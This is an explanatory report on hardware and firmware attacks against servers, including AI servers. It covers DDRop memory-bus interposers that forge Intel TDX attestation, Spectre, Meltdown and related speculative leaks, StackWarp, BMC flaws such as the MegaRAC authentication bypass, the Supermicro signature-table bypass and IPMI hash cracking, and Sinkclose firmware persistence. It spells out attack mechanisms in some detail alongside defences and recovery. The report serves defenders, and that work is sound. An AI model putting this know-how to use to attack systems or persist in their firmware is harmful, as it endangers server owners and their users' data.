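DDR5 modules check incoming commands for transmission errors, and if a module finds one, it ignores the command and alerts the processor. The DDRop interposer causes such an error on purpose and suppresses the alert. In the toy example, the processor writes 7 to location A, but the module ignores the write and keeps the old ciphertext, 4. When the processor next reads A, it decrypts the old ciphertext and gets 5.

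The parts for one interposer cost $159, not counting development and assembly. The attacker needs a few minutes of physical access to the machine to install it, then works entirely through software, with control of the hypervisor and the main firmware. Unlike the equipment for TEE.fail, the interposer runs at full DDR5 speed, so a customer cannot detect the attack by noticing slow memory.

DDRop uses dropped writes to greatest effect against TDX. The page tables of a protected virtual machine determine which memory it uses, so only a trusted piece of Intel firmware, the TDX module, may change them. When the hypervisor supplies memory for a new page table, the TDX module first fills it with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the page keeps its old contents, which the attacker has already arranged to decrypt to page-table entries of their choice.

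This works every time, and it gives the attacker's virtual machine access to any location in memory, including the TDX module's records about other machines. One of these records indicates whether a machine is in debug mode. The attacker does not have the key to the victim's records and can only scramble them, so each attempt has a 50% chance of turning debug mode on, as in the Fabricked attack. Once debug mode is on, the hypervisor copies the victim's decrypted memory and then restores the original ciphertext. The victim keeps running, and its attestation reports look the same.

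The attacker can also change the record of how their own virtual machine started. De Meulemeester and colleagues replaced this record with that of a legitimate machine, and the TDX module then issued a valid report for a machine with a backdoor. Unlike TEE.fail, this attack does not require a stolen key.

DDRop also works against Scalable SGX and SEV-SNP, since neither checks freshness. But SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on SEV-SNP as more limited, and the researchers claim forged attestation only for TDX.

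### What Intel's stronger mode stops

The attack on a victim's records succeeded only in TDX's default mode, called logical integrity. In this mode, the hardware marks which memory belongs to protected machines but does not check its contents cryptographically. Some Intel processors also offer a cryptographic integrity mode, which stores a 29-bit check value with each block of memory (Intel, 2026). An attacker who writes to a victim's memory without the victim's key would have to match this value by chance, which would take hundreds of millions of attempts on average.

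The stronger mode should prevent an attacker from switching a victim into debug mode or reading its memory. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers demonstrated both attacks only under logical integrity.

The forged measurement works in both modes. The attacker changes a record of their own virtual machine, so the processor encrypts the new data with the correct key and stores a correct check value. A dropped write also passes the check, because the old data still matches its old check value. The check can confirm that the right key produced the data, but not that the data is current. For a remote customer, the forged measurement is the more serious result, because the attacker can use it to send a false report that the machine is running the right software.

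Intel recommends its cryptographic integrity mode as additional protection against attacks that use aliases, such as Battering RAM. It offers the mode on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. The researchers demonstrated Battering RAM on third-generation Xeons, so the owners of those servers would have to buy new ones to use the mode. The mode still encrypts memory deterministically, so it cannot stop an attacker who only observes traffic on the memory bus.

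| Attack | Memory | Cost | Access besides control of the host | Main result | Available defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | DDR4, DDR5 | About $10 | Brief access to a memory module | Forged SEV-SNP reports | Check for aliases at start-up |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Interposer | Access to SGX memory; forged SEV-SNP reports | Cryptographic integrity on some newer Intel processors |
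| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Interposer and measuring equipment | SGX attestation key | None in existing hardware |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Interposer and measuring equipment | Key that certifies SGX and TDX attestation | None in existing hardware |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Interposer, installed in minutes | Control of TDX machines; forged TDX reports | Cryptographic integrity stops access to other machines, but not forged reports |

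### Outside the threat model

Intel and AMD do not dispute these results, but say that attacks on the bus of a running machine are outside their threat models. Intel cites a paper it published in 2021, when it introduced SGX on large servers, and says this kind of memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against changed or replayed data. Intel therefore decided not to assign CVE numbers to WireTap and Battering RAM, and TEE.fail did not change Intel's position.

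AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it had no plans for mitigations, and pointed to a table of excluded attacks in its technical paper on SEV-SNP. Both companies gave the same answer about DDRop. Red Hot Cyber reports that Arm, whose processors have a similar technology, also excludes physical access.

Researchers reply that the makers' threat models leave out the very attacker customers want protection from. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, wrote that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that makers and cloud companies present confidential computing as protection even from the cloud provider, which has the machines in its building. They also list as potential attackers technicians with access to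 the racks, people who handle the hardware during delivery, and authorities that can compel a provider to give them access.

Chuang and colleagues found that cryptocurrency networks' use of TEEs departs furthest from the makers' assumptions. Many of these networks let anyone join from anywhere with a machine that presents a valid attestation. Their users can't rely on a trusted data centre, since the TEE is meant to make trust in the operator unnecessary. TEE.fail and DDRop have refuted the argument, made by some of these projects, that physical attacks require expensive equipment and controlled laboratory conditions.

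As the makers say, they published the limits before the attacks. A customer who read Intel's 2021 paper or AMD's table would have known that the hardware did not protect against someone with an interposer. But a customer who relies only on the attestation result cannot see this limit. Neither maker's report shows whether the machine is in a guarded hall or on the attacker's desk. Since there is no update to install, an attacked machine can also remain fully up to date by every measure in its report.

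These attacks matter little to customers who trust the provider's management but worry about a remote break-in, and a dishonest technician would need control of the host as well as physical access. But on the processors tested, attestation gives almost no protection to customers who use it because they don't trust the owner. Intel advises customers to understand how the machines they rely on are physically protected, and says owners can identify the machines they control by their certificates. Some cryptocurrency projects have begun to accept only machines in known locations, which again requires trusting whoever guards the building.

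### What a repair would need

Intel has told the TEE.fail researchers that no microcode update can change the memory encryption circuit in its current processors, so a repair has to wait for new chips. Those chips must encrypt the same value differently each time, so that an attacker cannot recognise repeated data. They must also have a trustworthy record of what memory should contain, so that they can detect old data and missing writes. Counters with an integrity tree would do both, but Intel dropped them because they slow the processor and take up memory.

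TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes another AMD product, a line of programmable chips with a layer of sensors on the back that detects tampering. The chips are intended for customers such as defence and network-equipment makers, and AMD expects to have samples in the second half of 2027. The sensors protect the chip itself, but an interposer sits outside it.

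A faster alternative to the tree is to change the memory modules as well as the processor. An attacker who replays old data over the bus must also replay its old check value. *SecDDR* (2022) therefore proposes that the processor and the module protect just the check values as they cross the bus, so that a recorded one is useless later. This requires a small security circuit in the memory chips that normally store error-correction data. The designers expect little loss of speed, and the customer would not have to trust the rest of the module. But processor makers and memory makers would have to adopt the design together, and owners of existing servers would have to replace both the processors and the memory modules.

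## Speculative execution: leaks that are mitigated and not removed

Attacking the memory bus requires physical access to the machine, but an attacker can usually exploit speculative execution just by running a program on the same processor as the victim. In January 2018, researchers published two such attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, which affected processors in billions of devices. Intel has since corrected the cause of Meltdown in new chips, but the cause of Spectre remains in nearly every fast processor because it is one of the techniques that make them fast.

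### How a processor guesses ahead

A processor core may have to wait several hundred clock cycles for a value from main memory, and a program often needs that value to decide what to do next. Instead of waiting, the core guesses which path the program will take. It saves a copy of its registers, which hold the numbers it is working on, and continues along that path. If the guess was right, the core keeps the results and has saved the waiting time. If the guess was wrong, it restores the saved registers and has lost about as much time as it would have by waiting.

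The guesses come from the branch predictor, a circuit that records how earlier decisions turned out. If a check has succeeded a thousand times in a row, the circuit predicts that it will succeed again.

A core also keeps copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories. After a wrong guess, it restores the registers but does not remove the data it fetched from the cache. A program cannot look into the cache directly, but it can measure how long a read takes, and a quick read shows that the data was already there. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) points out that designers had thought wrong guesses were harmless because the processor reverses their official results.

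### Spectre's bounds check

Programs constantly check that a request stays within its limits. In plain words, such a check might look like this:

```
if position < length of list:
    value = list[position]
    read row number "value" of the table
```

Suppose the list has four entries, at positions 0 to 3, and position 9, which is outside the list, holds a secret number, 6. The attacker can choose the position and measure how quickly the rows of the table load, but is not allowed to read the secret.

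The attacker first sends several valid positions, so the predictor starts to predict that the check will succeed. Then the attacker sends 9 when the length of the list is not in the cache. While the core waits for the length, it proceeds as if 9 were valid, reads the 6 and fetches row 6 of the table. When the length arrives, the check fails because 9 is too large, and the core discards the work, but row 6 stays in the cache. When the attacker reads all the rows in turn, row 6 loads faster than the others, which reveals the secret.

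A real secret byte has 256 possible values, so the table needs 256 rows, and the attacker repeats the procedure for each byte. Kocher and colleagues read about 10 kilobytes per second this way on a laptop with an Intel processor. They found the weakness in Intel and AMD chips and in Arm-based phone processors from Samsung and Qualcomm. They also wrote a version in JavaScript, the language of web pages, that could read the private memory of the browser process running it.

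The program under attack contains no mistake. It checks the position correctly, and its official results are always right.

Another version of Spectre makes the predictor guess wrongly where a program will jump. The attacker's program makes many jumps that resemble the victim's, and the predictor then sends the victim to instructions the attacker chose. On the processors that Kocher and colleagues tested, the predictor did not distinguish between programs, and the two programs running at once on a hyperthreaded core shared it. Later attacks on virtual machines build on this version.

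### Meltdown, which new silicon could fix

In a Spectre attack, the victim's own code reads data it has permission to read, whereas Meltdown let the attacker's code read data it had no permission to read.

The kernel, the core of an operating system, used to keep its memory in every program's address space to make switching between the kernel and programs faster. A permission setting in the processor was supposed to stop programs from reading the kernel's part, but the affected Intel processors passed the forbidden data to the next instructions before enforcing that setting. Those instructions could leave a trace in the cache, as in the Spectre example. Because the kernel's part usually includes a map of all physical memory, an ordinary program could read almost everything in the machine's memory. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) reports speeds of up to 503 kilobytes per second.

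Operating systems responded by removing nearly all of the kernel from each program's address space, so that programs had little of it left to read. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) notes that researchers had already developed this defence against a different attack.

The hardware fix was comparatively simple in principle. A processor can keep guessing as long as it does not pass forbidden data to later instructions. But the fix had to cover every circuit that held such data. In 2019, *Fallout* (Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues) described a related leak in the store buffer, which holds data on its way from the core to memory. An ordinary program could use the leak to reconstruct what the kernel had recently written.

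### Why Spectre has no single patch

A similar repair does not work for Spectre, because the victim's code is allowed to read its own memory. The processor would have to detect a wrong prediction before the branch was resolved, or stop executing past unresolved branches. *Speculative Buffer Overflows* (2018) calls such execution the most important performance optimisation in these processors.

A programmer can protect one check by adding an instruction that makes the core wait for the result. A compiler could add the instruction to every check in a program, but Kocher and colleagues expected this to slow programs severely. Protecting only the code that handles secrets is not enough, because an attacker can use other code in the same process. Owners would also have to recompile older programs.

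Hiding changes to the cache until the core has confirmed its guess does not stop every leak. A discarded multiplication can delay the next one, and a discarded read can delay other memory accesses by keeping the bus busy. Both delays may depend on a secret, and another program may be able to measure them. Kocher and colleagues therefore called all software and microcode defences stopgaps. They wanted makers to specify what information a processor may reveal, so that programmers would know what they had to protect.

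Researchers have continued to find new attacks. *Speculative Buffer Overflows* showed that a wrong guess can also let an attacker write outside a list, which can redirect the instructions that the processor later discards. *SoK* (2021), a survey of software defences, describes Spectre as a family of attacks that also includes those exploiting wrong guesses about data. More recently, AMD received a report on how instructions compete for resources inside its Zen cores. AMD concluded that this competition could be used in a Spectre attack on all Zen processors, and referred programmers to its existing guidance.

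Some leaks are easy to close. On the earliest Zen chips, an attacker may be able to obtain data left in the circuit that divides fractional numbers. AMD says the operating system can prevent this by changing one setting.

### What the defences cost

How much a defence slows a program depends on how often the program does whatever the defence delays. For example, a program might need 1,000 cycles for a piece of work that includes one branch. If the branch depends on a value in main memory that takes 300 cycles to arrive, a core that has to wait for it will need up to 1,300 cycles, or 30% more. If the value is already in a cache and takes 4 cycles to arrive, the increase is at most 0.4%.

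The same reasoning applies to the defence against Meltdown. Separating the kernel from programs makes each switch between them slower. A program that calculates for long periods without calling the kernel will hardly slow down, while one that constantly sends small network messages or reads small files may slow down much more. The average slowdown for a processor is therefore a poor guide to the effect on a particular AI workload. A training job whose graphics processors do most of the calculation may lose almost no speed, but a service that prepares data on the main processor could lose more.

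### VMScape: from a rented machine to its host

VMScape, an attack that ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in September 2025, used misleading jumps to cross from a virtual machine to its host. Processor makers had already added hardware protection against the most obvious way for a virtual machine to influence the host's predictions, but this protection was incomplete, according to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*.

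The gap was in the part of the hypervisor that runs as an ordinary program. On many Linux hosts this is QEMU, which imitates disks and other devices for the virtual machine. A customer could train the predictor from inside a rented virtual machine, then wait for the core to switch to QEMU, where the false predictions caused QEMU to leak its own memory.

OODA Loop's *VMScape* reports that the attack read 32 bytes per second on AMD Zen and older Intel processors. The researchers extracted a disk encryption key in about 18 minutes. They could have read about 35,000 bytes in that time, and a key has only a few dozen, so they probably spent most of it finding the key.

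The host's operator has to install the Linux patches, because customers cannot. Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) says that existing mitigations on Intel processors can stop the attack, and that Intel engineers were working with Linux developers to apply them. The defence has to keep predictor state left by the virtual machine from affecting QEMU, for example by clearing the predictor after the virtual machine runs and before QEMU does.

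The security company Kaspersky considers a real attack on modern servers unlikely, partly because AMD's SEV adds protection. That assessment is reasonable for virtual machines that use SEV, but less reassuring for operators who rent out ordinary virtual machines to strangers, since the attacker needs no special rights on the host.

### Three flaws in AMD's Turin processors

In July 2025, AMD disclosed a group of vulnerabilities called Transient Scheduler Attacks (TSA), which let an attacker infer data from how long instructions take. Researchers at Microsoft and ETH Zurich found them by systematically testing how well processors keep programs apart, according to The Hacker News' *AMD Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025). AMD said at first that Zen 5 processors were not vulnerable to the two most serious variants, TSA-SQ and TSA-L1.

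It later corrected this. In November 2026, Google Cloud warned customers that both variants and a new one affect Turin, the Zen 5 generation of EPYC (The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026)).

| Flaw | Identifier | Data an attacker may infer |
|---|---|---|
| TSA-SQ | CVE-2024-36350 | Data that the core recently wrote |
| TSA-L1 | CVE-2024-36357 | Data in the core's nearest cache, across privilege boundaries |
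| TSA-Fill | CVE-2026-0004 | Data in the core's nearest cache |

Google had blocked these leaks between virtual machines, and between virtual machines and the host, before it issued the warning. Within a customer's virtual machine, a program may still be able to infer data from the kernel or from other programs running on the same core.

The customer has to close this path, first by installing a corrected kernel and then by waiting for Google to update the processor description it gives the virtual machine, which determines whether the kernel turns on its protection. The customer must then stop the virtual machine completely and start it again. Google warned that "Rebooting the guest OS isn't enough." A customer in the middle of a long training run has to save the work and interrupt it.

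Not all customers could do this immediately. As of 12 November, Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had corrected the new flaw only in its development branch. Google also did not explain how customers could tell whether the updated description had reached their machines.

Companies that own Turin servers need new firmware from the board maker as well as new software. AMD warns that the mitigation may reduce performance and leaves administrators to weigh this against the risk to their workloads. Its *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) had already stated that new microcode for the earlier processors works only with updates to the operating system and hypervisor. An owner who checks only the microcode version may therefore wrongly believe that a machine is protected.

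Google rated the problem medium. AMD considers the attacks complex, and neither company reported that anyone had used them. The correction for Zen 5 is still a reason to be cautious about lists of unaffected processors, because they reflect what the maker has tested and understood so far.

### StackWarp: a host that moves the stack pointer

StackWarp, which Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues disclosed in January 2026, also exploits a circuit that exists only to save time, but it is not a speculative-execution leak. It lets a hostile host control what a protected virtual machine does.

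A program keeps temporary values in a part of memory called the stack, along with the addresses it returns to after each subroutine. The stack pointer marks the current position in the stack. It changes so often that AMD's cores have a separate circuit, the stack engine, to speed up the updates.

The researchers found an undocumented control bit that affects this circuit. The attacker runs a program on one half of a hyperthreaded core while the protected virtual machine runs on the other half, and uses the bit to shift the virtual machine's stack pointer (The Hacker News). In a simplified example, the pointer is at position 100, and storing two values should move it to 98. If the attacker makes the core miss one of these steps, the pointer ends at 99. Software in the virtual machine may then read the wrong value for the result of a check, or return to the wrong place in its code.

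SEV-SNP's memory encryption does not prevent this, because the attacker never needs to read or write the encrypted memory. In demonstrations, the researchers bypassed the password checks in OpenSSH, which controls remote logins, and sudo, which grants administrator rights. They also ran their own code in the virtual machine's kernel.

In another demonstration, they recovered a 2,048-bit RSA private key from one faulty signature. RSA depends on two secret prime numbers, p and q, whose product n is public. A correct signature s of a message m satisfies

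sᵉ mod n = m,

where e is also public. To save time, many programs calculate one half of the signature with p and the other with q. If a fault spoils only one half, the result can reveal the primes.

With p = 5, q = 11, e = 3 and m = 2, the correct signature is 18, because 18³ = 5,832 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55. Suppose a fault in the half that uses 11 changes the signature to 8. An attacker calculates 8³ − 2 = 510, which is divisible by 5 but not by 11, so its greatest common divisor with 55 is 5. The attacker now has one of the primes and can calculate the private key. The same calculation is fast for real keys, although finding the primes from n alone would be impractical.

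StackWarp affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. AMD lists the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series and their embedded versions as affected. It released microcode updates in July and October 2025 and planned firmware for some of the embedded processors for April 2026. The researchers advise operators to install the updates and to temporarily switch off hyperthreading for virtual machines whose correct operation is especially important. This prevents an attacker from running on the same core at the same time as the victim, but it also limits each core to one program at a time.

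The Hacker News gives the severity as 4.6 out of 10, and TechRadar's *AMD CPU users beware* gives 3.2. Both scores are modest because an attacker must already control the host, but SEV-SNP is meant to protect against such an attacker. On Milan processors, part of the 7003 series, an operator with the root seed could also forge proof that the update was installed.

### Where these leaks matter for AI

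The main processor prepares data for the accelerators that run AI models, such as graphics processors, and manages communication with them. AMD announced in November 2026 that Turin processors would do this for Google's TPU 8tx, an accelerator system with confidential computing (AMD). In such systems, prompts, model weights and intermediate data pass through the main processor's memory. As with EntrySign, encrypting this memory does not protect data inside a core.

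The speed of a leak limits what an attacker can realistically steal. The table uses the published speeds to show how long it would take to read a 32-byte encryption key and 100 gigabytes of model weights, assuming the attacker knows where the data is and can read without interruption.

| Attack | Published speed | 32-byte key | 100 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown | 503 kilobytes per second | Less than a millisecond | 2.3 days |
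| Spectre | 10 kilobytes per second | 3 milliseconds | 116 days |
| VMScape | 32 bytes per second | 1 second | 99 years |

VMScape leaks data too slowly to be a practical way to copy a large model directly. But a key that decrypts the weights is small enough to steal, and an attacker who also obtains the encrypted file has the whole model. Leaking a user's 2,000-character prompt would take about a minute.

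The risk is greatest on hosts where different customers share processors, because anyone who can pay for a virtual machine can run the attacking program. The risk is also significant where a company runs untrusted code on its own machines. An AI service that lets users upload programs, or lets a model write and run them, may place that code beside its keys and other users' conversations. The Turin flaws matter here even if the cloud provider has fully separated its customers from each other.

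Spectre and TSA matter much less on a cluster whose only tenant runs nothing but its own trusted software. An attacker would first have to break in, and one who gained administrator rights could usually read the memory without a speculative leak. The owner might reasonably accept some of the remaining risk in return for speed. This does not apply to StackWarp on a rented cluster, because the attacker there is the host.

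## Server management controllers: flaws with patches and infections that stay

Several of the attacks described so far require someone to rewrite a server's flash chip or restart the machine many times. On nearly every server, a baseboard management controller (BMC) lets administrators do both over a network, and anyone who takes over the BMC can do the same. Most BMC flaws are ordinary software mistakes that makers can patch, but owners have a harder time finding out whether an attacker left malicious code behind before the patch arrived.

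### A second computer that is always on

*Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) explains that a BMC has its own processor, memory, flash chip, operating system and user accounts. It runs on standby power, so it starts before the main machine and keeps running after the main machine shuts down.

An administrator who logs in to a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) can see the server's screen, type on its keyboard and switch it on or off. They can also start the server from a disk image stored elsewhere, or reinstall its main firmware. AI servers such as NVIDIA's DGX H100 also have BMCs. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in common BMC firmware and wrote nine working exploits.

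The BMC and the main machine have little protection from each other. On many servers, software with administrator rights on the main machine can create a BMC account or replace the BMC's firmware without a BMC password. Some BMCs can also read the main machine's memory. In 2019, researchers used this access to recover keys from a machine locked by NotPetya, a destructive program that encrypts disks.

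One of these weaknesses, CVE-2019-6260, is permanent. The AST2400 and AST2500, two BMC chips made by ASPEED, contain circuits that let the main machine read and write all of the BMC's memory. Firmware can switch these circuits off but cannot remove them, so the protection lasts only as long as that firmware stays in place. Cloudflare learned that the flaw affected some of its servers, installed corrected firmware, and found no sign of misuse.

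### Physical access through the network

A baseboard management controller (BMC) gives a remote user much the same control over a server as someone standing next to it, who can start it from a USB stick, reinstall its firmware or cut its power. In SC Media's *IPMI bug in BMCs found after 22 years, exposes 24,000-plus servers*, a security executive said that "compromising the BMC is close to gaining physical access to the server".

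Many attacks, including the one on Milan, need only access to the flash chip, although others require attaching an interposer to the memory bus or opening a chip's package, which the BMC cannot do. Intel calls a rollback of its management engine a physical attack, but an attacker may be able to do it without entering the building if the server's BMC can rewrite the management engine's part of the flash chip.

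The attacker has to reach the BMC. Owners are supposed to keep BMCs on a separate network, but many servers let the BMC share the main machine's network port. According to Kerner's *Out of band, out of mind*, a BMC on these servers that loses its settings can pick up an address on whatever network the port is connected to. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that the security company Lava found 36,872 BMCs that responded over the public internet.

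### AMI MegaRAC: a way in without a password

AMI writes MegaRAC, BMC firmware that several server makers use in their products. The firmware security company Eclypsium discovered a serious flaw in it, CVE-2024-54085, which became public on 11 March 2025, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025).

MegaRAC has an internal connection for software on the server's main machine. The firmware decided whether to trust a request by relying on an address that the sender could falsify, so an attacker elsewhere on the network could gain control without logging in. The Hacker News (2025) rates the severity 10.0, the maximum, and lists ransomware, altered firmware and permanently disabled components among the possible consequences.

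Greenbone, another security company, names HPE's Cray XD670 and machines from Asus and ASRockRack as affected. The Cray XD670 holds eight NVIDIA graphics processors and is sold for AI work. The flaw resembles one that Eclypsium disclosed in 2023, but according to SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover*, it is unclear whether AMI's earlier fix was incomplete.

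On 25 June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. CISA did not identify any victims, so the scale of the attacks is unknown. NVD's record, *CVE-2024-54085*, gives 16 July as the deadline for action.

An owner who installed the update on that day had been exposed to a publicly known flaw for 127 days. The update fixed the flaw but could not show whether anyone had exploited it in the meantime.

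### Supermicro: three rounds of fixes

The AMI flaw let attackers into a BMC. A series of flaws in Supermicro's firmware could let attackers keep their access, because the BMC accepted altered firmware as genuine. An attacker needs administrator access to the BMC to use these flaws, or has to trick an administrator into installing the altered firmware.

Supermicro signs its BMC firmware, and the BMC checks the signature before installing an update. A table in the update lists the parts that the signature covers. The flaw was that the BMC trusted this table, which an attacker can change along with the rest of the file. The following example is simplified to two storage positions.

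| Update file | Position 1, which the BMC runs | Position 2, normally unused | Part the BMC checks, according to the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Supermicro's code | Empty | Position 1 |
| Altered | Attacker's code | Supermicro's code | Position 2 |

In both cases the BMC checks Supermicro's code and finds a valid signature. With the altered file, it then runs the attacker's code.

NVIDIA's researchers found the first of these flaws, CVE-2024-10237, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. The fix restricted what the table could contain, but the BMC still searched the file for the table and used the first one it found. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes how the firmware security company Binarly bypassed the fix by placing a false table in front of the real one. The bypass was assigned CVE-2025-7937.

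Binarly also found a similar flaw, CVE-2025-6198, in other Supermicro boards. These boards have a root of trust that is supposed to stop altered BMC firmware from starting, but it checked only the boot loader, so an altered operating system kernel still ran. The Hacker News (2025) gives the two flaws medium scores of 6.6 and 6.4, while Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* rates them high.

Binarly then bypassed the fixes for both flaws. Supermicro released a third round of fixes in January 2026, for CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) examines two boards. On one, the BMC now checks that the signature covers the table it reads, and on the other, it accepts signed parts only at fixed positions. The new checks also reject older, vulnerable versions, although Supermicro has kept the same signing key.

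Ivanov considers the flaws fixed, with one important reservation. On the second board, the new check is meant to stop someone who already has administrator access, but it runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an attacker with full control could bypass it.

Binarly has an interest in reporting such flaws because it sells tools for finding them, but Supermicro confirmed its findings. According to heise online's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards*, Supermicro had seen no evidence of attacks using the two September 2025 flaws.

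### AI servers in 2026

Lava's research in July 2026 included a company that rents out servers with graphics processors. The weakness is in IPMI, a management protocol that most BMCs support. Version 2.0 of IPMI requires the BMC to send a value calculated from the account's password to anyone who starts to log in, before they have proved who they are. An attacker can then test password guesses against that value on their own computer, without causing failed logins.

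The weakness has been listed as CVE-2013-4786 for more than a decade. BMC makers cannot fix it without departing from the specification, so owners have to turn IPMI off or block access to it.

Long random passwords help, but Supermicro's factory passwords are only ten capital letters long, which allows about 141 trillion combinations (26¹⁰). Lava estimated that eight graphics processors could try them all in an hour, or about 39 billion guesses per second. At that speed, trying every twelve-letter password would take 28 days, and every sixteen-letter password about 35,000 years.

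Lava recovered the factory passwords of two BMCs at the rental company, whose policy permitted such tests. The researchers did not log in, and the company closed the access after they reported it. Supermicro advises customers to replace factory passwords and said it would consider longer ones for future hardware.

In August 2026, Moore, a co-founder of the security company runZero, presented 123 further findings. Kerner reports that they were largely unpatched at the time and that some affected devices carried a million dollars' worth of graphics processors. In a sample of 130,448 management devices on companies' internal networks, Moore calculated that the new flaws raised the share an attacker could take over without a password from 8.3% to 29.2%.

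Some of the flaws are in OpenBMC, open-source firmware that Supermicro, NVIDIA, Intel and Google use in some products. In one flaw, an invalid request makes the BMC check the login against a default key in the public code instead of the user's password. Sharing code lets many companies use the same fix, but they also share the flaw until each installs that fix. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), a post on runZero's website, disclosed critical OpenBMC flaws on 15 September.

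AI servers may also contain a second management controller, on the board that holds the graphics processors. On NVIDIA's GB200, GB300 and B300 systems, an administrator of the BMC could also gain administrator access to this controller, according to a September 2025 record in GCVE (2025). GCVE (2025) also lists a similar flaw in NVIDIA's earlier eight-processor Hopper systems. An attacker who had taken over the BMC could therefore use these flaws to get closer to the hardware that runs the models.

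InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) points out that large AI installations connect thousands of servers through shared management networks, so an attacker who compromises one BMC may be able to reach others.

### Sinkclose: an infection in the main firmware

An attacker can also hide below the operating system without using the BMC. Enrique Nissim and Krzysztof Okupski of the security company IOActive presented one way to do this, called Sinkclose (CVE-2023-31315), in August 2024. Bryant gives its severity as 7.2 and says it affects AMD processors dating back to 2006, including EPYC.

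The flaw gives an attacker who already controls the operating system access to System Management Mode (SMM), the board firmware's hidden mode. The processor keeps SMM code in a protected area of memory. A setting called TClose, intended for early start-up, redirects access from that area to ordinary memory. The firmware later locks the area, but on affected chips an attacker could turn TClose back on. The next time a core entered SMM, it would run code the attacker had placed in ordinary memory.

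AMD issued fixes for many of the affected chips, and these stop an attacker from using the flaw again. But an attacker who used it earlier may have altered the main firmware in the flash chip, and most motherboard makers don't configure AMD's check of that firmware.

On a board without the check, the infection starts before the operating system and remains after the owner reinstalls that system. The infected firmware may also interfere with any program used to inspect it, so the owner may have to read the flash chip directly with a separate device.

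### Why a patched machine may not be clean

Unlike a faulty boot ROM, Sinkclose, the AMI flaw and the Supermicro flaws can be fixed on machines already in use. The owner cannot tell whether anyone has exploited a flaw just from knowing that it is unpatchable or that it has been patched. To show that a particular machine is clean, the owner needs evidence about its past or a way to check every place an infection could survive.

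A management controller's own reports are poor evidence of what firmware it is running. In 2021, the security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, malware that infects the firmware of HPE's iLO 4 management controllers. When an administrator tried to update the firmware, iLOBleed faked the installation and stayed in place. It could also erase the server's disks on command.

Checking the firmware may not be enough either. Moore found BMCs that accept a backup of their settings without checking a signature. An attacker can add a file to the backup, and the BMC will run it at every start. A factory reset does not remove the file, and the firmware itself remains genuine.

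| What the owner does | What it replaces | Where an infection may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reinstalls the operating system | Software on the disk | Main firmware and BMC |
| Replaces the disks | All data on the disks | Main firmware and BMC |
| Updates the main firmware | Main firmware, if the update really runs | BMC |
| Updates the BMC | BMC firmware, if the update really runs | Main firmware and BMC settings |
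| Rewrites one flash chip with an external device | Everything on that chip | Other chips, which may infect it again |

Some cloud companies rent out whole servers instead of virtual machines, so each customer has administrator rights on the main machine. If the main machine can change the BMC without a password, one customer could leave an infection for the next. Providers can prevent this by disabling the connection between the main machine and the BMC, and Moore reports that some do.

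Delays in patching give attackers more time. In October 2026, TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* reported a critical flaw, CVE-2026-97631, in EDK II, open-source code that many manufacturers use as the base for their main firmware. The fix became public before the disclosure planned for January 2027, so attackers could study it while manufacturers were still preparing their own updates. TechRadar found no sign of exploitation, but the update alone would not be enough for anyone infected during this period.

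### What recovery takes

The most direct way to check for infected firmware is to switch the server off, attach an external reader to each flash chip and compare the contents with a trusted copy. Infected firmware cannot falsify the result because it is not running. But the owner needs the maker's exact image, and has to account for settings and serial numbers that differ between machines.

The owner should rewrite both the BMC's chip and the main firmware's chip before restarting either, because each may be able to infect the other. If this took half an hour per server, a cluster of 10,000 servers would take one technician 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of work. This is manageable for a few suspect machines, but an owner who suspects the whole cluster may have to check a sample and accept some uncertainty.

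An attacker who controlled the BMC probably has its passwords, because IPMI requires the BMC to store them in a form it can read back. Those passwords still work after the chips are cleaned, so the owner has to change them everywhere they were used.

A separate root-of-trust chip can make such checks routine. Cloudflare describes using one to verify the BMC's firmware before the main firmware loads, so the check doesn't rely on what the BMC reports about itself. But the chip has to check everything the BMC will run. Supermicro's root of trust did not check the kernel, and a chip that checks only firmware would miss a malicious file in the settings. The chip also has its own boot ROM, and a mistake there would be permanent. Some companies publish the designs of such chips so that outsiders can look for mistakes.

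If the owner cannot read every chip, or the work would cost more than the mainboard, the owner can only scrap the mainboard. Scrapping it is also safer after an attack that changed a chip's fuses, because rewriting flash memory does not restore them. The owner of an AI server will want to keep the graphics processors, which may be worth far more than the mainboard. But they have their own firmware, and replacing the mainboard does not remove an infection there.

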